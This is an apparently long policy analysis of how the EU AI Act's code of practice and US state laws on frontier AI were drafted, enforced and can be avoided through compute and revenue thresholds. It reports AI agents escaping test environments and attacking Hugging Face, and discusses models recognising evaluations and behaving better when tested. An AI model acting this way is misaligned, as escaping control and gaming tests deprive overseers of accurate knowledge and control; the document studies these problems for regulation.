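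| Whistleblower protection | Stronger: spells out duties such as "secure and confidential internal reporting channels" | Weaker: companies promise "not retaliating" and an annual notice about an AI Office mailbox | Weaker: protections become examples of a "healthy risk culture" |

Between December and July, the list of risks, the publication duty and the whistleblower protections became weaker, while the rules on external evaluation, similar models and incident deadlines became stronger.

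The December draft's exemption for similar models would have let a careless developer avoid outside evaluation by showing that its model was no more dangerous than one already on sale in Europe, even if the older model was dangerous. Krueger's objection to judging models by their marginal risk applies here. Under the final text, the model used for comparison must itself be safe enough. As in the December draft, a company can also do without an external evaluator if it cannot find a suitable one.

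California law requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks anyway, so the weaker publication duty matters more for a company such as Mistral, which falls under Article 55 but, by the earlier estimates, not under the American laws. The AI Office still receives every signatory's framework, so the change mainly affects what researchers, journalists and competitors can see.

The final code's rules on reporting incidents go further than SB 53's in some respects. CSIS lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count as a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt.

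Some of the largest changes concerned how outsiders could measure compliance. The December draft proposed performance indicators with numerical targets. Under one of them, a company would set a level it considered unacceptable for 100% of the risks it identified. The March draft dropped all of these indicators, and the chairs told readers not to expect them in the final version.

The March draft set a demanding level of security. Companies would have had to protect unreleased model weights against well-resourced non-state attackers and meet at least the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The final chapter no longer names the RAND level, and it has each company define the attackers it guards against, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders.

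### Whether the drafters traded safety for signatures

Critics suspected the drafters were giving way to the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the safeguards in the March draft "considerably diluted from the first draft", although it welcomed the stricter rule on external assessment. The seven MEPs had all led negotiations on the AI Act for their political groups or committees, so they knew what Parliament had meant the code to cover.

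The best evidence of the companies' influence is the December draft, in which the chairs explained many of their changes. Providers had complained that publishing their reports on each model was too burdensome and went beyond the act. "To address concerns, we eased disclosure requirements", the chairs wrote. Providers also feared that having to send these reports to the AI Office would turn into a system of approval before release, so the chairs made the reports due only when a model goes on the market.

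Some respondents wanted stricter requirements for external assessment than those in the first draft, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. The chairs said they had revised the commitment to address both concerns. They specified when a company needed an outside assessor, allowed it to explain why it could not find one, and made clear that it could disagree with the assessor's recommendations.

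The German parliament's public register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister (2025), lists two papers on the drafts that Microsoft's German subsidiary appears to have filed. According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the subsidiary updated its entry on 8 April 2025, the same date that appears in the second paper's file number.

The first paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to assessments every six months, to a target for the share of engineering hours spent on risk assessment, and to "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. The drafters later dropped the numerical targets and the six-month schedule. In the final text, a company must reassess its framework when it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the framework is still adequate.

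The second paper was less successful. It proposed making external assessment optional and removing harmful manipulation from the list of mandatory risks, but the final code kept both requirements. Bengio defended mandatory external assessment by saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The paper also proposed ending mandatory reports of near misses, and the final deadlines cover only serious incidents. On this record, industry won most of its arguments about paperwork but lost the one about external assessment, which probably matters more for safety.

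None of this shows that a drafter offered a weaker provision in return for a signature. The experts may have changed the text because they found an objection convincing. They also had to stay within the AI Act, and when the chairs presented the final chapter, they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" as well as "difficult trade-offs".

The legal explanation is convincing for publication, because Article 55 doesn't require a company to publish its safety framework. It doesn't require outside evaluators either, and the act's preamble allows internal or external testing. But the drafters kept external evaluation, which was more than industry thought the act permitted them to ask for.

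The legal explanation is weaker for risks to fundamental rights. The act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "fundamental rights", but it also requires the risk to be specific to the abilities of the most capable models. A much simpler model can discriminate against job applicants. The drafters could therefore defend leaving discrimination out, though the definition did not require it.

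An EU directive already protects whistleblowers, and the code might only have repeated it, but the chairs did not think this protection was enough. In their statement on the final chapter, they cited "the limitations of current legal protections" and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for reports about AI. The directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it may do little for a safety researcher employed in San Francisco.

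Industry groups welcomed the direction of the changes. Twelve digital industry associations called the March draft "encouraging - but still insufficient", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In July the German association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the text of the law. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, also saw "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies would have praised the changes whether the drafters made them for legal reasons or to win signatures.

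Most of the leading American developers signed the EU Code of Practice, but Meta refused the whole code and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The final text was therefore stricter than the most reluctant company would accept, which a binding law behind a voluntary code should make possible.

OpenAI, Google and the other signatories might have accepted a stricter text, though nobody outside those companies knows how much stricter. The concessions may therefore have weakened the code without gaining any signatures, and Meta's refusal to sign does not show otherwise.

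xAI's choice is harder to interpret. Its objections concerned the rest of the code, especially the rules on copyright. It may have agreed with the safety chapter, or it may have expected the chapter to require little that it would mind doing. The European Commission's list of signatories cannot distinguish these motives.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments, and the final law does not contain this ban.

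CSIS describes several other cuts to the bill. An early version required third-party evaluations, but this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The cap on penalties fell to a tenth of its earlier level.

Legislators also changed which developers the act covers. An earlier version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and to distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power. Legislators probably included the second group in response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. CSIS suggests that they dropped it because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss. That is a good reason to broaden the rule, but legislators removed it without replacing it.

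The amendments strengthened the act by adding loss of control to the risks it covers and by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Both changes brought New York into line with California.

A company that must publish a framework in California has little reason to fight the same duty in New York, but a strong reason to fight a ban on releasing dangerous models. New York's negotiators could therefore settle on California's level of regulation, which the largest companies already had to accept. Federal pressure may also have contributed, since Trump issued his order against state AI laws only days before Hochul signed the act.

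New York shows that a law can end up close to what companies will accept even when they have no formal say. The theory about consent explains only part of this, because companies can't refuse to be bound by a statute. But they can threaten to leave, fund political opponents or persuade a governor to ask for changes. A legislator who needs the governor's signature may then have to satisfy some of the companies too.

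### Which bills became law

CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier developers, including six state bills, in an analysis that runs to June 2026. It found that the strictest approaches "failed to gain traction", while more modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". It called the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator".

Three of the six bills became law, in California, New York and Illinois. Two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still at an earlier stage, and only SB 1047 had failed, by veto. One veto is weak evidence about what happens to strict bills in general. The cuts to successful bills are better evidence, because legislators in both California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation before their bills became law.

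Illinois is the main exception. Its legislature kept a requirement for an annual independent audit, which the other two states had dropped. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, so even this law went no further than two leading companies would accept. This may mean that a standard can rise when the leading companies change their minds, but seldom rises when they all oppose the change.

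An incident can also change what politicians consider acceptable. In its June analysis, CSIS judged that a mandatory kill switch had lost support, because none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Newsom's experts recommended emergency shutdown powers.

Laws may resemble company practice for reasons other than lobbying. CSIS points out that many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before helping to write the European code, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the code's vice-chairs, also co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The same few companies commented on nearly every proposal. Legislators may also copy company practices because there is little other experience of managing these risks.

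### What the rules added to existing practice

A law that mirrors industry practice can still restrain the least careful developer if it copies the practice of more careful ones, as the 2% ceiling did in the five-developer example. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected the March draft of the European code to work as a compliance tool "rather than a means of robustly raising the bar", but still saw considerable value in making practices consistent across the industry.

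The rules required more testing for dangerous capabilities than some companies reported doing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism or cyberterrorism. Meta and xAI were among the other four. They may have run tests without reporting them, but under Article 55 a company must be able to document its evaluations to the regulator.

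SB 53's deadline for transparency reports was also stricter than the practice of at least one covered developer. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before the law took effect, but did not publish a safety report until August. The duty to report incidents is new as well. According to CSIS, neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law necessarily included one.

The European code's requirement for external evaluation probably also exceeded what the least careful companies were doing, though the gap has narrowed. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examine their models before release. CSIS does not list Meta among them. These agreements are voluntary, whereas the code requires signatories to have a model externally evaluated before release unless a valid exemption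 applies. The Illinois audit will go further from 2028 because it covers a company's whole framework.

Like the state laws, the final code does not set how much risk a company may take. Each company writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk and must justify them. It must also state whether governments influence its release decisions, but it needs nobody's permission to release a model. A developer could therefore test more, report more and submit to outside evaluation, and still release a model that a more careful rival would hold back.

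The main limit on this freedom is the code's requirement that a framework be "state-of-the-art". In the December draft, the chairs explained that a company should take account of its competitors' published frameworks and adopt the best known procedures, but that its framework need not be the "most detailed, most thorough, or most conservative". The AI Office could use this requirement to hold a careless developer closer to the level of the leading companies. But if the leaders weaken their own frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, they may lower the state of the art and therefore the level the code requires of everyone else.

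## Whether regulators can check compliance and punish breaches

Suppose a developer with a closed model says in its safety framework that it protects the weights against professional criminals, but any of its engineers can copy them to a laptop. Before the company is penalized, someone has to discover the breach, a regulator has to prove that it is illegal, and officials have to decide that the case is worth pursuing. If someone discovers half of such breaches, the regulator can prove half of those, and officials pursue 40% of the provable ones, the company faces a 10% chance of a penalty. These numbers are invented, but the chance shrinks quickly whenever several steps can each fail.

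### Who can find a breach

California's SB 53 makes the company publish its framework, so the Attorney General can read it, but the framework would not mention the laptops. The act gives no official the power to inspect a company's security or test its models. The Attorney General has general investigative powers, including subpoenas, but needs some reason to use them. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and the company's own summaries of the risks of internal use.

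Tips are most likely to come from employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 protects only staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A security engineer who complained about the laptops would probably qualify, but a recruiter who overheard the complaint would not.

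The EU offers several ways to report a suspected breach. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous inbox for people who work with model providers, such as engineers and contractors. Officials can use the inbox to ask follow-up questions. Businesses that build on a model can also complain about its provider. But the general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, so a watchdog group could not use it to report a breach of Article 55. In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, though poor security does not count as an incident until something goes wrong.

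### Staff, access and legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office has the largest publicly known staff of any AI regulator. In 2026 it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures come from a reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to a Polish MEP who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

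The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. Even so, 40 safety specialists are not many for an office that deals with more than 30 companies.

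SB 53 sets no staff numbers or budget for either of the Californian offices that apply it. The Office of Emergency Services has recruited at least one frontier AI researcher, Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. According to that report, California's early choices include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident information.

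The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has no enforcement record because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois will leave much of its compliance checking to private auditors starting in 2028.

| Who checks | Staff and money | What they can see | What they can test | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 staff, 38 more announced in July 2026, and a panel of 60 experts | Any document needed to assess compliance; incident reports | Models, including weights, source code and hosting infrastructure | The Commission can order changes, withdraw a model and fine its provider |
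| California Office of Emergency Services | Not set by SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | Nothing under SB 53 | Nothing |
| California Attorney General | Not set by SB 53 | Published documents, whistleblowers' reports and whatever a subpoena produces | Nothing under SB 53 | Can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York Department of Financial Services | New office; the act applies from 2027 | Companies' disclosure filings and published documents | Depends partly on rules it has yet to make | The Attorney General seeks the main penalties |
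| Illinois auditors | Developers pay them, from 2028 | Unredacted documents and other materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whether staff follow the framework; the act does not spell out tests of models | Nothing, but the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report |

### The first European requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he was well placed to know because his law firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be the date of the first requests, because Borak quoted a Commission spokesman about them on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend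 of 29 August, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

Companies had to reply to the letters, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". The AI Office can send a "simple" request that a company may lawfully ignore, but only about certain AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Mondaq explains that a separate article covers the models underneath them. The official text of that article, the European Commission's *Article 91*, says the provider "shall supply the information requested". A lawyer may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

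A company can be fined for refusing to answer, or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if it has broken no other rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This gives the AI Office a second way to punish the company with the laptops. That company may have breached its cybersecurity duty if it admits the problem, but if it claims that only a few trusted employees can reach the weights, it has also misled the regulator, which may be easier to prove.

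The requests covered this kind of weakness. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on an interview Virkkunen gave the news outlet Euractiv, lists questions about cybersecurity and the physical protection of models. Companies had to explain how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. They also had to describe what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

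The Code of Practice requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, with exemptions, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not. Virkkunen nevertheless told the Portuguese newspaper ECO that the act imposes this obligation. A company that signed the code would find it hard to dispute this requirement. Meta, which refused to sign, could argue that its internal tests satisfy the act, and the Commission would then have to show that they were inadequate.

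A separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. Borak gives the same figure for all the requests together, so it isn't clear how many companies received the safety questions. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

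The European Commission wrote to Chinese companies, among others, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not published any names, so outsiders can't tell whether it wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI.

The Commission would not say in September whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that had not been in informal contact with the AI Office. Starting with the least familiar companies is a reasonable way to look for careless ones, but regular contact with a regulator doesn't show that a company is careful. The Commission had been in close contact with OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

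### What the Commission did next

By October, officials were reviewing the replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that officials were still analysing them in early November. Arab 48 stressed that the requests did not mean the Commission had found a breach or imposed a sanction.

On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but their reports were incomplete. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

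Any reporting duty is limited because a company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and a regulator can hardly prove that the company hid one. Officials could instead examine the company's monitoring system, as well as its reports, to judge whether the system was good enough to detect an escape.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may not learn whether it did so in time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The date would show whether there was a case to investigate, because Article 55 requires reports without undue delay and Cornelißen cites a press report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks.

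The act also may not apply to every escape. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and many of the incidents began in tests of unreleased ones. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. A company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge this reading in court.

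Punto Informatico calls the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that requests for information are the usual first step and that investigations might follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the act's advisory forum on its enforcement work. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or an order against any provider of a general-purpose model.

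### Evaluations, orders and fines

If a company's answers are insufficient, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. Officials can demand the model's weights and source code, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to change its internal state while it runs. They can ask for every kind of access employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

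The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could see which questions the evaluators asked and, before the next test, train the model to handle them well.

Some developers cooperated before they had to. The title of IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* indicates that OpenAI gave officials access voluntarily, and Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. The new power to require access matters most for companies that would otherwise refuse.

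After an evaluation, the Commission can order the company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Cornelißen notes that officials would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These commitments could go further than the wording of the act. The company with the laptops might promise to keep its weights on machines that no single employee can copy them from. The Commission could later penalise it for breaking that promise, without a court having to decide what "adequate" cybersecurity means.

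Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with confidential material removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice.

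This could take far longer than the few months between one frontier model and the next. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, which means evidence that points to a breach on first examination. Interim measures are therefore the EU's best means of dealing with a dangerous release, if officials learn of the danger in time.

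Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He compared the AI Act with earlier EU laws on privacy and cybersecurity, and thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

### California's record so far

No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. In the most prominent allegation of a breach so far, the Midas Project complained in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required.

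In its defence, OpenAI argued that the framework required the safeguards only if a model had strong hacking skills and could also operate alone for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on indirect ones.

To win a case, Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to persuade a court that the framework did not contain OpenAI's condition, or that the model met that condition. Experts could test the version on sale, but they would need OpenAI's internal results to see what the company knew when it released the model. Bonta has not announced any action on the complaint. This doesn't show that OpenAI complied, since prosecutors may drop a case for lack of evidence or time.

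Bonta has acted more openly under other laws. In January 2026 he began investigating xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Two days later he used state laws on sexual images and unfair business practices to demand that the company stop. The following month he said his office was building up an AI oversight programme. SB 53 would not have applied to the images, because it deals with deaths, serious injuries and property damage on a much larger scale.

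Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* notes that in January the European Commission also used another law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to open an investigation into X over Grok. Grok's output was publicly visible, but nobody outside a company can see how well it guards its model weights, so even an active regulator may miss the carelessness most likely to cause a catastrophe.

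Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face also relies on general law. He seeks $2,500 per violation, which would total about $42.5 million if a court counted each of the roughly 17,000 automated actions as a violation, though it might count far fewer. The lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, so Bonta may learn more about the company's precautions from this case than from anything it must file under SB 53.

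### What outside audits can establish

Auditors are good at checking whether people followed a procedure. If a framework requires two managers to approve every use of a model's weights, an auditor could check 200 random entries in the access log for both approvals. If all 200 had them, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of entries broke the rule. The auditor still wouldn't know whether anyone had made copies that never appeared in the log, or whether two approvals were enough.

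The Illinois audit will mostly be of this kind. It takes place once a year, and a developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor may discover that a test is missing long after people have begun using the model.

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be rehired. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

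The EU's rules for its own evaluations are closer to the Gujarat reform. The Commission appoints the experts and must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, though such contracts don't automatically exclude them. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since many people who can test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

Testing the model itself is harder because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could be expected to identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

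Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real conversations. An evaluator who ran 1,000 realistic tests would have less than one chance in 20,000 of missing it. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and never did it in those, the expected failure rate in testing would fall to 0.1%, and the evaluator would have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Repeating the same tests would help only as long as the model failed to recognise some of them.

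Evaluators with deeper access can try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The Commission's right to change a model's internal state would allow its experts to try the same. An auditor in Illinois might not be able to, because the act entitles auditors only to materials "reasonably necessary" for an audit of compliance with the framework.

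Another remedy is to watch how a model behaves in ordinary use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on the road, where the cars' software no longer detected an official test. For AI, this means monitoring real conversations and agents' actions, which the August requests covered. But the records usually belong to the developer, and examining them could compromise customers' privacy.

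### What a fine can deter

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters a breach when

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. Under SB 53, the highest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. With a 10% chance of having to pay it, the expected cost is $100,000. The fine therefore deters only breaches worth less than that, and skipping a safety test that would delay a major release by a week is probably worth far more.

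The table applies the same 10% chance to other maximum fines. The last column shows how likely the fine would have to be to deter a breach worth 10 million (dollars for the state laws, euros for the EU).

| Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters at a 10% chance | Chance needed to deter a gain of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| California: $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible with one violation |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation: $3 million | $300,000 | Impossible with one violation |
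| EU, turnover of €400 million: €15 million | €1.5 million | 67% |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion: €600 million | €60 million | 1.7% |

The state laws deter more effectively when one decision leads to several violations. California could deter a breach worth $5 million at the same 10% chance if it could prove 50 separate violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each. But a company that skipped one test for one model would have committed far fewer.

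Hiring more inspectors raises the chance of a fine, but how much that deters breaches depends on the size of the fine. If better enforcement doubled the chance to 20%, SB 53 would deter breaches worth up to $200,000 to the developer, instead of $100,000. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the equivalent figure under European law would rise from €60 million to €120 million. A larger staff would therefore help California little unless the state also raised the maximum fine or gave officials power to stop a release.

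The European figures are upper limits because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and will rarely impose the maximum fine. With a 10% chance of a €30 million fine, the same company's expected cost would be only €3 million. A fine also has little effect on a company that doesn't pay it, as the Clearview case showed.

An order to withdraw a model can cost a company more than the maximum fine. If a company earns €4 billion a year in Europe, all from one model, three months off the market would cost it €1 billion, compared with a maximum fine of €600 million. A 10% chance of such an order would deter breaches that gain the company up to €100 million. This works only if the company sells enough in Europe for the lost revenue to matter.

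## How developers can avoid the duties without breaking the law

A company that arranges its affairs so that a duty never applies avoids the fine it would risk by hiding a breach, though its conduct may be just as dangerous. The table lists five ways to do this and separates what companies have done from what they could do. Most of the documented conduct has ordinary commercial or technical reasons, and nobody has shown that its purpose was to avoid a law. Meta's conduct comes closest to deliberate avoidance, because the company blamed European regulation when it withheld models from Europe.

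| Route | Laws most affected | Documented | Only possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying below a compute threshold | All | Developers train small models on larger models' answers, and sell models that compute for longer before answering | Doing either to stay below a threshold |
| Keeping revenue below the limit | California, New York, Illinois | No known case | Selling through an independent company, or dividing a training run |
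| Using a model only internally | EU AI Act | Companies use new models for weeks or months before release | Never releasing the best model, to avoid duties |
| Writing a vague safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Vague wording is common, and OpenAI has called its own framework ambiguous | Choosing vague wording to avoid penalties |
| Moving training or release | All, to different degrees | Meta withheld some models from Europe | Moving training to escape a state law |

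### Staying below a compute threshold

Distillation lets a smaller "student" model gain much of a larger "teacher" model's ability with far less training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates what a model can do from the size of the original training run.

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and releases a student model trained with 5 × 10^24. California's SB 53 still requires the company to have a safety framework, because of the teacher. But on the most natural reading of the act, the student isn't a frontier model, so the company can release it without a transparency report.

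The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are stricter. A developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but it must count the compute the teacher used to generate private training data, including answers the developer discarded. For example, training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If a teacher with 500 billion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating all of them adds 10^25 operations, which puts the student over the EU threshold.

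Synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count toward the total, so the developer could publish the data and bring its total back to 3.6 × 10^24, though competitors could then use the data too. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25.

New York's legislature removed the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A&O Shearman notes that the clause applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing in total, so it would not have covered a small company that distilled a competitor's model. Legislators could restore the clause without the spending threshold.

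Developers can also save compute by building a large model out of a smaller one they have already trained. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the saving at 20% to 76% and considers halving the thresholds for such models. Halving might not be enough, because with a 76% saving, a model that would normally take 10^26 operations takes 2.4 × 10^25, which is less than half the American threshold.

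A developer can also make up for less training by spending more compute each time someone uses the model. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once, and 500 give it a 99% chance. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but somebody with 500 designs for a new drug would have to test them in a laboratory.

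*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules imposes duties based on the compute spent when a model is used. It suggests that extra compute at that stage could let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says an older model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times as much compute.

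The same paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models that developers have trained to benefit from long computation. By the earlier estimates, this would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's largest model. It would also cover many smaller developers, since a model with 30 billion active parameters reaches 10^24 operations after training on fewer than six trillion tokens.

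Another option is to count all compute, including what customers use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could monitor it, but warns that they would have to learn what their customers were doing, and that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts of compute. A model's legal status could also change with each customer. The EU's remedy is simpler, because the Commission can place a capable model in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute. The American states could adopt a similar power, but they would need staff who can judge capabilities.

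### Keeping revenue below the limit

A company can't avoid SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a separate subsidiary. According to the bill text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state adds the developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

A laboratory could stay below the act's revenue threshold for large developers by licensing its model to an independent distributor, which would not be an affiliate. If the distributor sold access for $2 billion a year and paid the laboratory $400 million, the laboratory's revenue would be too low to make it a large developer, and the distributor would not be a developer at all. There could also be disputes over control, because the act's definition of an affiliate doesn't say how large a shareholding is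 enough.

A fast-growing company can temporarily avoid most of the duties without planning to. The test counts what a company earned in the previous calendar year, so one that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 avoids most of the duties until 2028.

The affiliate rule applies only to revenue. For compute, the act counts only what a single "person" has used or intends to use. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues training it with another 6 × 10^25, the model's total exceeds the threshold, but arguably neither company's does. A court might treat the two as one developer, particularly if they planned the whole run together. The legislature could remove the doubt by combining affiliates' compute as well.

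Lawmakers could count all sales of a developer's models toward the revenue limit, whoever makes the sales. They could also return to the original RAISE Act's definition of large developers, which was based on spending on computing. A company can hardly train a frontier model without that expense, so the test would also catch well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. The EU has no revenue limit to avoid.

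### Using a model without releasing it

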